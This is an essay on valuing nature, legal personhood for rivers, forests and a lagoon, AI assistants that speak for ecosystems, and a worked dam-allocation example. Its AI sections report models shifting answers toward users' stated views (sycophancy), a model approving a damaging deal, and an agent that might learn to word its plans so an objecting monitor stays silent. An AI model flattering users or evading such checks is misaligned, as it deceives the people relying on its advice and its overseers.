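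Many people believe that relational and intrinsic value can't be priced. Costanza and colleagues reply that valuing an ecosystem does not mean privatising it or putting it up for sale, and that prices should be used alongside other approaches. They are right that a price does not create a market, but an optimiser can trade something away without one. If an agent's reward includes a price for a sacred grove, the agent will give up the grove for anything that scores slightly more.

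In 2022, the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES published an assessment of how people value nature, which identified more than 50 valuation methods. It concluded that political and economic decisions rely on too narrow a set of values, mostly those that markets reflect, and neglect people's relationships with nature and its value for its own sake. Fewer than 5% of published valuation studies reported that a policy decision had used their results. The assessment's conclusion supports having an agent price services such as flood protection, where money can buy a reasonable substitute, but leave the grove out of the calculation.

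## A river, a forest and a lagoon with legal rights

A legal right can keep a sacred grove out of the calculation, because a court can forbid its destruction whatever the timber would sell for. In a 1972 article, *Should Trees Have Standing?*, the American law professor Christopher Stone argued for giving such rights to forests, rivers and other natural objects. At the time, if a factory polluted a stream, only people could sue, and only for their own losses. A landowner downstream might not bother to sue, or might stay quiet because they sold supplies to the factory. If the landowner did sue, the court counted the lost fishing income and ignored the rest of the damage. Any compensation went to the landowner, who had no duty to spend it on the stream.

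Stone proposed giving the stream standing, which is the legal ability to bring a case, and having a guardian bring the case on its behalf. The court would count injury to the stream itself, and the remedy would have to benefit the stream. He suggested measuring the damage by the cost of restoring the stream and paying that amount into a fund for the restoration.

Suppose a factory saves $50,000 by dumping waste that costs the landowner $20,000 and would cost $200,000 to clean up. If the factory expects to compensate only the landowner, it gains $30,000 by dumping, so an agent that runs it for profit will dump. If the factory expects to pay for the clean-up, it loses $150,000 by dumping.

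Critics asked how anyone could know what a stream wants. Stone replied that a guardian could say a stand of pines needs the smog to stop with more confidence than a company's directors could say "the company" wants to pay a dividend. This argument is convincing for smog but less so for a dam whose releases help fish and flood nests, because the guardian then has to choose between parts of the same ecosystem. Stone also said that giving trees rights would not ban all tree cutting.

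That same year, Justice William Douglas cited the article in a US Supreme Court dissent, arguing that natural objects should be able to sue for their own preservation. The court did not adopt the idea. Bustos reports in *Rethinking Nature's Rights* (Harvard Environmental Law Review, 2026) that no American plaintiff has yet won a case by relying on nature's rights. Other countries have been more receptive to the idea.

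### The Whanganui River

The Whanganui flows from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The Māori tribes, or iwi, who live along it regard it as an ancestor and pursued claims over it for more than a century. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled these claims and made the river, together with its tributaries and connected wetlands, a legal person.

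Two people jointly hold the office of guardian, called Te Pou Tupua. The iwi nominate one and the government the other, but both must act in the river's interests. The Whanganui Chronicle reported that the first two, Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, would serve for three years and represent neither the iwi nor the government. The guardians look after the river's land, administer a fund for its health and can take part in official proceedings that affect the river.

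Genesis Energy's Tongariro hydropower scheme was already diverting water from the headwaters when the Act passed. The Act preserved existing water permits and the existing rights of state-owned and partly state-owned companies, so Genesis did not have to return any water. Its permits run until 2039. A new scheme wouldn't need the guardians' consent to dam or divert the water, but it might need their consent to build on the riverbed, because the Act transferred the government's parts of the bed to the river.

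The Act mostly works by placing duties on officials. Under some laws they must "recognise and provide for" the river's legal status and four values, one of which describes it as a single living whole, while under others they need only "have particular regard" to them. Officials keep their discretion, but they may treat the river's status as the deciding factor, and they must explain in their decisions how they met the duty. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice (2016) noted that under the Resource Management Act, then the country's main planning law, the stronger duty would be limited to work on regional policy statements and plans. The river therefore has weaker protection when officials decide on water permits than when they prepare plans.

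When Genesis's permits come up for renewal, the guardians could argue for more water in the headwaters. The council could refuse to renew the diversion permits because of the river's status, or renew them on the old terms as long as it explained how it had considered the river. Until the permits change, an agent operating the scheme can run it as before. The Act will affect the agent's decisions only if someone uses the river's status to set a permit condition, such as a minimum flow.

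People with competing uses for the river meet in a strategy group of up to 17 members. The iwi appoint up to six of them and local councils up to four. Genesis, a power company, appoints one, and others represent conservation, tourism, recreation and farming. The group's main task is to write a strategy for the river's health and well-being, which officials must take into account. The Act defines health and well-being to include economic health, so Genesis can argue that the group should consider its revenue.

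An early report in the Whanganui Chronicle quoted one person who said they had seen no "discernible difference to the way we operate". That is weak evidence about the river's condition, but there was little reason to expect a quick recovery, because the Act sets no minimum flow or pollution limit and left the diversions in place. The Act's clearest effect has been on who takes part in decisions.

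### Los Cedros and the burden of proof

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature as a whole the right to exist and to maintain and regenerate its cycles. Any person or community can demand that the authorities enforce this right, so a forest doesn't need an appointed guardian. Los Cedros is a 6,400-hectare cloud forest in north-west Ecuador, where loggers and farmers have cleared almost all the old forest. In 2017 the government granted the state mining company ENAMI two concessions that overlapped the forest, and then a permit for initial exploration. The local municipality sued on the forest's behalf.

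Ecuador's highest court, the Constitutional Court, decided for the forest by seven votes to two in *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021). ENAMI had argued that the effects of mining were well understood and that its permits already dealt with them. ENAMI and the environment ministry also said that no damage had occurred, since the project was only at the exploration stage.

The judges applied the precautionary principle, which they distinguished from prevention, where people know what harm an activity will do and how likely it is. Precaution applies when the activity could do serious and irreversible damage but science can't establish the effects or their probability. The state must then take effective measures in time to avoid the damage. It can ban the activity, but the judges said that other measures, such as a suspension or further studies, may be enough when the possible harm is less grave.

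Los Cedros easily met the first part of the test. The court listed 125 plant and animal species there as threatened with extinction, two of them critically endangered. The uncertainty was equally clear, because nobody had studied the forest's bats or finished cataloguing its plants. The ministry and the company had no specific evidence that mining would not harm these species. The judges placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, so this lack of evidence counted against the mine.

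Under the court's test, a plausible risk of extinction is enough to hold the project back until someone produces evidence that it is safe. An agent with a typical reward function may ignore the same risk, because it needs a probability for each harm to calculate expected value. If nobody can supply one, its designer may leave the harm out, and the agent then acts as if the probability were zero.

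The judges also criticised how the ministry had issued the exploration permit. An applicant entered data into a computer system, which issued the permit automatically. The court found no sign that anyone at the ministry had considered the forest's rights or the scientific information about its species. This criticism would apply to an AI agent that approved permits by checking that a form was complete. It would apply less clearly to one that assessed the ecological evidence well, but the public authority would still be responsible for the decision.

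The court banned mining and all other extraction in Los Cedros and cancelled the permits. It ordered the companies to remove any infrastructure and pay to replant the land they had cleared. It also gave the ministry a year to change its permit rules and told the ombudsman, an official who defends people's rights, to inspect the forest every quarter. The judges held that the duty to protect nature applies throughout Ecuador, so a mining company can't assume it may dig on land just because it is outside a national park.

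One of the judges in the majority, Enrique Herrería Bonnet, agreed with the result but worried about the reasoning. Scientists can almost never list every effect of an activity, so if uncertainty were enough to forbid something, the principle could forbid nearly anything. He thought it meant only that a state can't use uncertainty as an excuse to delay protection. The requirement of serious and irreversible damage partly addresses his worry. Clearing the only known site of an orchid would meet it, but a fertiliser dose that might slightly lower a common beetle's numbers wouldn't. Judges still have to decide which risks are plausible, and they may know little about the place. According to the magazine Distillations, two of the judges first saw the forest on a visit after the ruling. One of them, Agustín Grijalva Jiménez, had drafted the ruling, and he later wrote in *Rights of Nature and the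 right to a healthy environment* that judges must examine the evidence impartially but eventually have to take a position.

Protecting the forest also protected people who wanted clean water from it. The court found that the permits had violated the neighbouring communities' rights to water, to a healthy environment and to be consulted. But not all of the communities opposed the mine, and Bustos cites Los Cedros as a place where people disagree about mining jobs. The judges told the ministry to promote work compatible with the forest's rights, but this helps only if such work becomes available.

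There is good evidence that the mining stopped. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Are Rights of Nature Working?*, researchers at New York University visited Los Cedros in October 2022 and May 2024 and interviewed people involved in enforcing the ruling. The MOTH Project's *Implementing the Rights of Nature* reports that they found operations had ended and no mining infrastructure remained. The government had only partly carried out the other orders. Verfassungsblog's *Are Rights of Nature Working?* (2024) adds that the ruling did little to involve local communities and that the forest is still vulnerable. The researchers assessed compliance and did not survey plants or animals, but keeping the mine out is most of what an ecologist would ask for in an almost intact forest.

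### The Mar Menor

The Mar Menor needs repair as well as protection. It is a shallow saltwater lagoon on the south-east coast of Spain, next to a plain of intensive vegetable farms. Fertiliser from the farms has fed algae in the lagoon for decades. In 2016 a bloom turned the water green and blocked the light, which killed most of the plants on the lagoon bed. Large numbers of dead fish washed ashore in 2019 and 2021. More than 600,000 people signed a petition for a new kind of protection, and in 2022 the Spanish parliament passed Law 19/2022, which made the lagoon and its drainage basin a legal person.

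Any person or organisation may sue in the lagoon's name, even if they own no land there and have suffered no loss, and they can recover their full legal costs if they win. This makes suing much easier than it was for Stone's landowner, who needed to have suffered a loss and be willing to pay for a lawyer. The law also set up a committee of public officials and citizens to represent the lagoon, a monitoring commission whose members act as guardians, and a committee of scientists.

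The right-wing party Vox challenged the law, and in November 2024 Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it by a majority. The court ruled that parliament could give an ecosystem legal personality, but did not decide how much pollution violates the lagoon's rights.

The law requires authorities to limit, stop or refuse permission for activities that put the lagoon at risk, but it sets no numerical limit on nitrogen per hectare. Farmers' limits come from other rules, such as a regional law of 2020 that already restricted fertiliser around the lagoon. The river basin authority was also already acting against farms that irrigated without a licence. An agent setting fertiliser doses there would have had much the same numerical limits before and after the lagoon became a legal person. But the farm it works for now faces more potential plaintiffs, so its owner has a stronger reason to keep records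 of what was applied and what drained away.

Suppose the agent never exceeds the permitted dose, but nitrate from the field still reaches the lagoon. The farmer would argue that the authorities approved the dose. Someone suing for the lagoon would argue that the approval was invalid, since the law invalidates official acts that violate the lagoon's rights. A judge would have to weigh algal growth in the lagoon against jobs on the farm, with little guidance from the law's text. Until courts decide such cases, a cautious designer would look for ways to keep the agent well below the permitted dose.

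Evidence of ecological improvement would be hard to interpret. Decades of fertiliser use have left nitrate in the groundwater under the farms, and this nitrate would keep seeping into the lagoon for years even if farmers stopped using fertiliser. A storm can also wash in a large amount at once. If the water does get clearer, the older restrictions on farming may have contributed more than the lagoon's new legal status.

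### Guardians and their other interests

A guardian may have reasons to be lenient with a polluter. In a 2016 ruling on damage from mining, Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the rights of the Atrato River and named the state as one of the river's guardians, although the case was about the state's own failure to protect people and the river. The court also appointed the local communities that had brought the case, though they had not asked to represent the river. In India and Bangladesh, some appointed guardians appealed or asked for changes to the law.

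Countries have tried several arrangements:

| Ecosystem | Who speaks for it | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Two people, nominated by the iwi and the government | No veto over the use of water |
| Los Cedros, Ecuador | Any person or community | Nobody has a duty to act |
| Mar Menor, Spain | Official bodies, and anyone who sues in its name | The bodies include people with a stake in farming |
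| Atrato River, Colombia | The state and local communities | The state may have to oppose itself |
| Marañón River, Peru | Indigenous organisations and government bodies | Its guardians may disagree |

People who make their living from a river shouldn't be kept out of decisions about it. They often know it best, and a plan they reject is unlikely to work. The New Zealand Act sensibly gives farmers and the power company places in the group that writes the strategy, while the guardians owe their duty to the river alone. The company can then argue openly for its own interests.

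Letting anyone sue is another safeguard, because someone else can act if an official guardian stays silent. But plaintiffs have their own interests. Landowners on the Vilcabamba River brought Ecuador's first successful case in 2011, after a road project caused flooding and erosion on their property. Their interests happened to coincide with the river's. A landowner who wanted to block a neighbour's wind farm could also claim to speak for a river, and a court would have to consider the evidence of harm rather than the motive.

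### Vague duties and unpaid bills

Courts in Colombia tend to give every ecosystem the same rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. Bustos points out that the courts rarely explain what these rights require, or whether the rights mean the same for a forest as for a river. A dam operator, for example, could restore a river to its condition last year or before the first settlers, and the two might need very different amounts of water. An agent can't follow a duty to restore until someone chooses a baseline and a measure.

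Vagueness has some advantages. Ecuador's constitution doesn't mention Los Cedros or its orchids, but its broad wording let judges protect a forest where scientists were still discovering species. A statute that listed particular pollutants would not cover the ones nobody had thought of, and a reward function has the same limitation. Courts can still issue specific orders based on a broad right. A ban on mining in a forest covers a lot, but an inspector can check compliance quickly.

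Enforcement is a more serious problem. The Vilcabamba landowners went back to court in 2018, complaining that the authorities had not carried out the ruling. In Colombia, the Supreme Court recognised the rights of the Amazon forest but created no body to monitor compliance, and judges often order restoration without providing money for it. Companies still extract oil from Ecuador's Yasuní National Park, even though 59% of voters supported a ban in a referendum. Ordinary environmental laws also go unenforced where governments are weak or depend on mining revenue, so poor enforcement is only partly an argument against giving nature legal rights. The Los Cedros case suggests that compliance is more likely when the main order is to stop doing something. Cleaning up a river requires years of funded work by many people.

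Granting rights to an ecosystem can also make enforcement harder if it leaves out people who stand to lose from it. A lower court in Colombia recognised the rights of the Páramo de Pisba, a high-altitude grassland where people mine coal. The miners objected that they had no say in decisions that affected their livelihoods, and the Constitutional Court overturned the recognition. The lower court might have avoided this by hearing the miners first and planning how to replace their income.

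### What a right adds to environmental law

The legal scholars Mauricio Guim and Michael Livermore argue that specific rights for people and organisations are more likely to protect the environment than rights for ecosystems. Many countries already let residents sue over pollution and recognise a human right to a healthy environment. Bustos is more sympathetic to nature's rights, but she concludes that the plaintiffs in every case her article covers could probably have won without such rights.

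Los Cedros partly supports this. A provincial court had already cancelled the exploration permit in 2019 because the government had failed to consult nearby communities. That ruling relied on people's rights and stopped the project for the time being, but the government could have held a consultation and reissued the permit. The Constitutional Court later found that mining threatened the forest's own rights, which led to a ban that a better consultation would not remove. So nature's rights did add protection, though a strong conservation law could have imposed the same ban.

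In Spain, legal rights mainly allow people to go to court on the lagoon's behalf. In New Zealand, they provide a permanent representative and a reason officials may give for refusing a permit. These rights don't replace a nitrate limit or a minimum flow. They are most useful where such limits are missing, too weak or ignored, because someone can then challenge the authorities on the ecosystem's behalf.

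The law professor Noah Sachs makes a different objection, that enforceable rights for nature take decisions away from elected governments. Judges far from the Amazon ruled on its future, and one of them later admitted he had known little about the region's history. This is a fair criticism of rights that courts invent by themselves. It applies much less to Ecuador, where more than 60% of voters approved the constitution, or to the Mar Menor, whose law began as a citizens' petition. In November 2025, Ecuadorians rejected a government proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution. Environmentalists had feared that the assembly would delete the rights of nature, though the proposal covered much more than the environment.

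### A relative or a rights-holder

One of the four values in the Whanganui Act is the Māori saying "I am the River and the River is me." It describes a relationship that carries responsibilities, and legal rights don't fit that relationship well. In Western law, a right typically belongs to a separate person who can assert it against others. If the river is a separate legal person, its interests can compete with those of the iwi, who may not regard themselves as separate from it.

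Some scholars therefore read the Whanganui settlement mainly as recognition of Indigenous rights. The iwi negotiated it over many years, and legal personality was a form the New Zealand government could accept. Elsewhere, courts have borrowed the language of Indigenous philosophy while leaving Indigenous people out. Some elders in the Colombian Amazon had never heard of the ruling that granted rights to their forest, according to research that Bustos cites. Other critics fear that a government could use a forest's rights to restrict the people who have looked after it.

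The alternative isn't always better for those people. A group of Kukama women sued over oil spills and mining pollution in Peru's Marañón River, which their communities use for drinking water, food and transport. In 2024 a court recognised the river's rights and made Indigenous organisations guardians alongside government bodies. The plaintiffs chose this legal form, and it gave them an official role, which a fine for the polluter would not have done. The practical test is whether the people with the closest ties to a place helped to design the arrangement and can change it.

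A rule that an agent must maintain a minimum flow in the Whanganui can protect fish, but it can't fulfil a family's duty to care for the river. The agent could keep the water above the limit every day while its owner closed the bank where people hold ceremonies. The agent's designer would have to ask those people what they need, and some of their answers would be about access and authority rather than water.

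### Making the rights workable

Bustos proposes that legislatures, courts and expert commissions all help clarify nature's rights. Legislatures would decide what a right requires, which agencies enforce it and who pays. For a river, the requirements could include water quality standards. Courts would explain how they weigh an ecosystem's rights against human rights, and judges would be trained in the history and conflicts of the regions they rule on. Expert commissions would advise on the science, bring in Indigenous knowledge and monitor what happens after a ruling.

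A 2024 Colombian law recognises the rights of the Ranchería River, which is especially important to the Wayuu people. It sets up a guardians' commission with places for local communities, and requires two public watchdogs to monitor enforcement and the responsible agencies to set money aside. This is clearly better than a court order without these provisions, though Bustos warns that steady funding may still be hard to secure.

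Her proposals would also make the rights easier to build into software. An agent that opens a gate every few minutes needs specific limits, such as how low the river may fall in August, rather than a phrase like "respect for the river's cycles" that a judge can apply case by case. Experts could translate the right into flows, temperatures and seasons, and revise these as the evidence improves. But the numbers could come to replace the right, so the guardian should still be able to object if the fish decline while every number stays within its limit.

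### Recent rulings and bans

In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights became the first international court to recognise the rights of nature, in an advisory opinion on climate change. Many Latin American countries accept its jurisdiction, including Ecuador, Colombia and Peru. The court said that states must avoid causing significant environmental damage and must actively protect, restore and regenerate ecosystems. Three judges dissented from the recognition of nature's rights. Bustos notes that the opinion doesn't settle basic questions, such as whether these rights belong to all of nature or only to especially important ecosystems. A mine or farm won't have to change anything until a government or national court applies the opinion, but lawyers can now cite it when they challenge a permit.

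The United States has not accepted the court's jurisdiction, and supporters of nature's rights there have mostly relied on local and tribal law. In Virginia, the Rappahannock Tribe has recognised the Rappahannock River's rights in its constitution and opposes Caroline County's plan to take water from the river. The state decides on the county's permit under state law, which the tribe's constitution can't override. The tribe can still argue that the withdrawal would harm fish or its own members. So a pumping station's operator needs to know whose law, if any, recognises a river's rights.

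Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for ecosystems. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies in the state to grant or recognise it for bodies of water, land, plants and non-human animals, as well as for artificial intelligence. Idaho had passed a similar ban in 2022. Personhood for an AI agent raises different questions from personhood for a river, because the agent makes decisions that can harm the river. Under the Utah law, if an agent drains a wetland, neither the wetland nor the agent can be a party to the case. Someone else with standing would have to sue, and the people and companies that own or operate the agent would have to answer for the harm. The law leaves pollution limits in place and still allows the state to set a minimum flow.

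## An AI assistant that speaks for an estuary

A river's guardians can't attend every meeting that affects it, and most ecosystems have no guardian. Some researchers are testing whether a language model could argue an ecosystem's case while people make their plans. In an early attempt in 2022, described in *Becoming animist*, McConville used a single sentence to tell GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that it was a spokesperson for the biosphere. When he asked who it was, it answered that it was an AI created by OpenAI. It advised humans to work together to protect the biosphere, which is too general to help anyone with a decision such as choosing a building site.

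### Choosing a site for a campus

In *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026) trained a language model on ecological data about the large Tagus estuary near Lisbon and instructed it to emphasise ecological concerns. They call the assistant biocentric, or centred on living things. The first author's ITI profile, *Rudolfo V. Marques Félix*, describes the research as a master's dissertation that used ChatGPT. He was inspired by Zoöp, which Canal180's *Multispecies Assemblies* describes as a way of running an organisation so that the interests of non-human life play a part in its decisions.

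Participants chose a site for an imaginary university campus with advice from either the biocentric assistant or a human-centred one. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, but people who had used the biocentric assistant reflected more on the environment when they justified their choice.

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If 15 of 30 people chose the greener site with the human-centred assistant and 20 of 30 chose it with the biocentric one, the shift would be large enough to matter to a city, but it could easily arise by chance. With 200 people in each group, the same proportions would be convincing. So the Tagus result doesn't rule out that a biocentric assistant affects choices, though it gives no reason to expect a big effect.

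The change in people's reasons is harder to interpret. ITI's *Can AI Speak for Nature?*, a summary from the Lisbon institute where the team works, treats it as a sign that the assistant can influence how people decide even when the outcome stays the same. That could matter in real planning, because officials often have to publish their reasons and opponents can challenge them. But participants had just read a series of ecological arguments, and some may have repeated them. A campus built on a mudflat also does the same damage whatever reasons people give for it. The language models in HarvestBench showed a similar gap between recognizing harm and acting on it.

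### Where its opinions come from

If the assistant objects to a site because wading birds feed there, the objection might come from a bird count in its data, from the instruction to favour ecology, or from the human writing that the underlying model learned from. A designer can check by deleting the bird count and asking again. If the assistant raises the same objection in much the same words, the count had little influence on it.

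Even the data reflect someone's choice. An earlier working paper, *ChatGPT-based representation of the Tagus River through the river putative microbial profile* (2024), based its representation on the microbes that probably live in the river. An advocate for the microbes and an advocate for the birds could disagree, since bacteria that thrive on sewage would do worse in cleaner water.

The model's background opinions are easier to measure. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models 17 statements from a German survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had answered in 2024. Seven statements measure feelings, such as worry about the environment we leave to future generations, and ten measure beliefs, such as whether growth has natural limits. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10.

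Nineteen of the models scored above the German average on both scales, and only four scored below it on both. But 22 were within one standard deviation of the average, a range that covers about 68% of Germans. Most models therefore answered like a fairly ordinary German who leans pro-environment. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin made a clear difference.

This is mildly reassuring, but the survey doesn't test whether a model can represent an estuary. Many of its statements are about people, including their health, standard of living and grandchildren. A model can agree with all of these and still value a mudflat only for what it does for humans. Iglesias-Blanco and Baldassarri (2023) found human-centred biases in both a language model and an image-captioning program. Grasso, Locci and Di Caro (2025) tested GPT-4o for this kind of bias, and define human-centred language as language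 that describes animals, other living things and natural features solely by their use to people.

The models were also unreliable about money. Kunkel and colleagues asked what a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, and most answers fell between €50 and €200, well below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of €300. When they asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether they asked for the figure in billions or trillions. A wetland price from such an assistant is therefore too unreliable to use in another agent's reward function.

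The finding that bears most directly on advocacy comes from three of the models. Kunkel and colleagues gave each model a professional role ("You are a CFO") and, separately, told it that the user had that role ("I am a CFO"). They measured how far its answers moved from its usual position on the two scales combined:

| Model | Average shift when the model gets a role | Average shift when the user states a role |
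|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

These are large shifts, given that the 31 models' usual scores all lay between about 6 and 10. The role of an environmental charity employee raised the scores, and the role of an economic liberal lowered them. When users described their own views, the answers tended to move towards those views, which AI researchers call sycophancy. An estuary's advocate with this tendency might soften its objections once it learned that it was talking to the port's finance director. The test used survey questions, so a model with firm instructions and local data might hold its position better, but a designer should check this by having people with different jobs ask it the same question.

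### A koala in the meeting

Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, studied what happens when such a voice joins a discussion. They ran a workshop about an Australian bushfire scenario with fifteen researchers who study how people use technology. In the first exercise, three groups worked without AI and each chose something to represent. Two picked a gum tree and one picked a platypus. The gum tree groups suggested fire simulations, interviews with experts and Indigenous knowledge, while the platypus group preferred to tell the story of one animal's day.

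The groups then talked to an AI koala, whose instructions drew on interviews with specialists. Its American accent made it sound to several people more like a chatbot than a koala. Others said it sounded like it was lecturing and would suit teaching better than advocacy, which they expected to involve asking questions and challenging people. Some doubted that one koala could represent the many animals and species that a fire affects. Watching the koala cross a road in a virtual-reality headset made its situation easier to understand, but one participant warned against turning animals into "Disney characters". Another suggestion was to have a ranger speak instead in some settings.

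Fifteen design researchers can't tell us how a planning committee would react, and Tran and colleagues are running a further study with people who plan for crises. The workshop is most useful for identifying what can go wrong.

An estuary is harder for an AI assistant to represent than an animal such as a koala. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) recommends that designers treat animals and plants as if they had intentions, because this helps to predict what they will do. The method works less well for the water, mud and tides that make up much of an estuary. The species living there also have different needs, and an assistant that says "I" on behalf of all of them hides the conflict between a fish that needs a deeper channel and a bird that feeds on exposed mud. It would be more honest to report the effects on fish, birds and water quality separately and let people choose between them.

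### Adviser or objector

An assistant like this could also work alongside an agent that manages an activity, such as dredging in a port. *Frontiers of conservation* argues that environmental decisions should include representatives who speak for non-humans, and distinguishes them from experts, who advise on how to reach a goal. The assistant could take either role. As an expert, it would tell the dredging agent which week would do the least harm to young fish. But if the agent is rewarded only for cost and channel depth, it has no reason to follow that advice unless dredging that week is as cheap as dredging in any other.

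An objector would have more influence, because its objection would pause the work until a human guardian decides. Whether the guardian could keep up depends on how many decisions there are. Suppose the port agent makes 1,000 decisions a year, 20 of them harmful, and the assistant objects to 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It would raise 67 objections a year, 18 right and 49 wrong. A guardian could review one or two a week, but after a few months of mostly false alarms would be tempted to dismiss every objection. The two harmful decisions that the assistant missed would go ahead, and the port could point out that the estuary's own advocate had not objected.

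With the same error rates and 100,000 gate movements a year, the guardian would face about 18 objections a day. An assistant that raises objections therefore suits slow decisions, such as when to dredge or where to build. Fast decisions, such as when to move a gate, need fixed limits, and the assistant could help by noticing when those limits no longer protect the fish.

If objections delay the work, an agent that learns from its results may learn to describe its plans in ways that don't trigger objections. The objector should see the planned action and the state of the water directly rather than rely on the agent's account.

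### Sensors, independence and someone to answer for it

Without field measurements, an assistant would say the same thing on the day of a fish kill as on any other day. *Ambassador Trees* (Calvo, 2026) describes prototypes in which AI translates signals from sensors on and around trees into something people can converse with. For an estuary, the equivalent signals would be oxygen, salinity and temperature readings, along with regular counts of birds and fish. These measurements still don't show what the estuary needs. Oxygen in a salt marsh can fall naturally overnight, so an ecologist has to decide which falls count as harm.

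The assistant also has to find the right research and show where its answers came from. A University of Cambridge study found that carefully designed systems can retrieve conservation evidence about as well as experts, but that asking a general chatbot is unreliable. The University of Exeter is building a planning assistant from the documents of Natural Resources Wales, the Welsh environmental regulator. It answers only when it can point to supporting text. This would address a concern from the koala workshop, where participants asked how anyone could check the animal's claims. It wouldn't fill gaps in the evidence, however. *Putting Large Language Models into Environmental Context* (Jiang, Zhu and Ren, 2026) lists uneven geographic coverage among the pitfalls of environmental models, so an assistant may represent a little-studied estuary less well than the Tagus.

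Independence matters because the operator has an interest in what the assistant says. Microsoft describes how the solar company Urbasolar uses its own biodiversity chatbot in approval procedures, where it can answer general concerns by pointing to species that live and breed at its existing sites. Those observations may well be accurate and useful, but a company that chooses a chatbot's documents and writes its instructions can't also present it as speaking for the ecosystem.

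Training may make an assistant harder to sway. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) gave five models extra training text about how humans, AI and the living world depend on each other. In a test that never named the ecological harm, the original model approved a damaging deal when the operator's mandate favoured it. The retrained model declined, and generally kept declining even when told to make the deal look greener than it was. This is promising for an assistant whose job is to object, but such training also gives a lot of power to whoever picks the text, and outsiders would find the result hard to check. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) points out that good behaviour in tests doesn't show how deep a disposition goes, and outsiders can only test behaviour when a model's inner workings are private.

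Someone also has to answer for the assistant's mistakes. A human guardian with a legal duty to the estuary could choose its data, publish its instructions, withdraw bad objections and explain the good ones in court. The guardian should also limit how long an objection can delay a decision. In *Relational representation*, Cano-Pecharroman and O'Donnell quote the scholar Mihnea Tănăsescu's warning that nature's rights can leave little room for deliberation and place people's interests below nature's. Giving the assistant a permanent veto would make that problem much worse.

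### Who stops talking

In the koala workshop, people hesitated to speak while the agent was responding, and they talked less to each other. They saw the koala as the centre of the conversation rather than as one participant among many. Fluent speech may add to this effect. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes language as one of the strongest cues that something has a mind. Even babies about a year old tended to treat a furry brown box as an agent when an adult chatted with it and it beeped back.

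The risk of silencing local people is serious on an estuary because they may know things the model doesn't. Someone who has gathered clams there for 40 years may know which bank went bad after the last dredging but never have written it down. Kunkel and colleagues note that language models often lack informal, undigitised and Indigenous knowledge. They also cite research in which chatbots preferred small technical fixes and rarely held investors responsible for environmental damage. An AI advocate with those tendencies might ask residents to use less detergent without holding the port responsible for any damage it causes.

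Cano-Pecharroman and O'Donnell distinguish speaking about nature, speaking for it and speaking with it. Speaking with a river depends on a relationship close enough for people to recognise how it acts and responds. According to Melbourne Law School's *How do we speak for nature?*, such a relationship can take generations to develop. The idea of speaking with nature comes from Indigenous law and from communities that have long lived beside rivers. A recently set up AI model can speak about the Tagus and perhaps for it, but it lacks the long relationship needed to speak with it.

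People can also speak for an ecosystem themselves. *Aesthetic sustainability* describes a "Council of Care" in Siribinha, a Brazilian fishing village affected by a huge oil spill in 2019. Villagers, biologists and social scientists took the roles of beings in nature and worked out responses to the spill together. This gives local people a central role, but it takes too much of their time to repeat whenever a port moves its dredger.

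Supporters of AI voices have good replies to some of these objections. No one speaks for the mudflat at most planning meetings, so an imperfect advocate may be better than none. Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok argue that the usual call for "human-centred" AI overlooks the moral needs of non-human entities. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* urges designers not to wait for a method that works for every kind of entity. Human decision-makers are biased too, and Kunkel and colleagues accept that a model's recommendation may still be greener than a person's. Companies, like rivers, cannot speak for themselves, and they have long had legal representatives.

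These replies justify trying such an assistant where the estuary would otherwise have no advocate. They are much weaker where residents already speak for the estuary but struggle to get officials to listen, because officials could consult the software instead of the residents and say they had listened to nature. Planners could test whether this happens by holding similar meetings with and without the assistant, and comparing how much residents speak and how often the final plan uses something only residents knew.

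## One dam, three objectives: a price, a limit and a guardian

Researchers have tried prices, limits and guardians on different ecosystems, which makes them hard to compare. An invented dam can test all three on one decision. Each season, an agent divides 100 units of water between farms and a river. If the farms get x units, their crops are worth

10x − 0.05x²

in thousands of dollars, and the river gets the remaining 100 − x. Its fish die out if it gets fewer than 30.

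When the farms already have x units of water, one more is worth about 10 − 0.1x to them. This value stays above zero until x reaches 100, so an agent whose objective has no ecological term gives the farms all the water.

Suppose the designer adds a reward of 4 for each unit left in the river. The agent then irrigates until another unit of water adds only 4 to the value of the crops. Solving 10 − 0.1x = 4 gives x = 60, which leaves the river 40. If the designer enters 2 by mistake, the agent stops at x = 80, which leaves the river 20 units, too few for the fish. The correct price of 4 also leaves only 20 units if crop values double, because another unit on the fields is then worth 20 − 0.2x, which equals 4 at x = 80.

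A minimum flow of 50 units works without a price. The agent takes all the water the minimum allows, so the farms get 50 units regardless of what their crops are worth.

| Objective | Farms | River | Crop value | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ecological term | 100 | 0 | 500 | Die out |
| Price of 4 | 60 | 40 | 420 | Survive |
| Price of 2, by mistake | 80 | 20 | 480 | Die out |
| Price of 4, crop values doubled | 80 | 20 | 960 | Die out |
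| Minimum of 50 | 50 | 50 | 375 | Survive |
| Minimum of 50, crop values doubled | 50 | 50 | 750 | Survive |

Compared with the price of 4, the minimum costs the farms 45 in a normal season and 210 when crop values double.

### The price inside a limit

With a minimum of 50, one more unit would be worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the farms. This is the limit's shadow price, and an agent that earned 5 for each unit left in the river would choose the same split. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* that, when costs and benefits are known and well behaved, every limit has a price that produces the same result.

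The shadow price measures what the farms give up, which may be very different from what the river is worth. It rises to 10 when crop values double, although nothing about the fish has changed.

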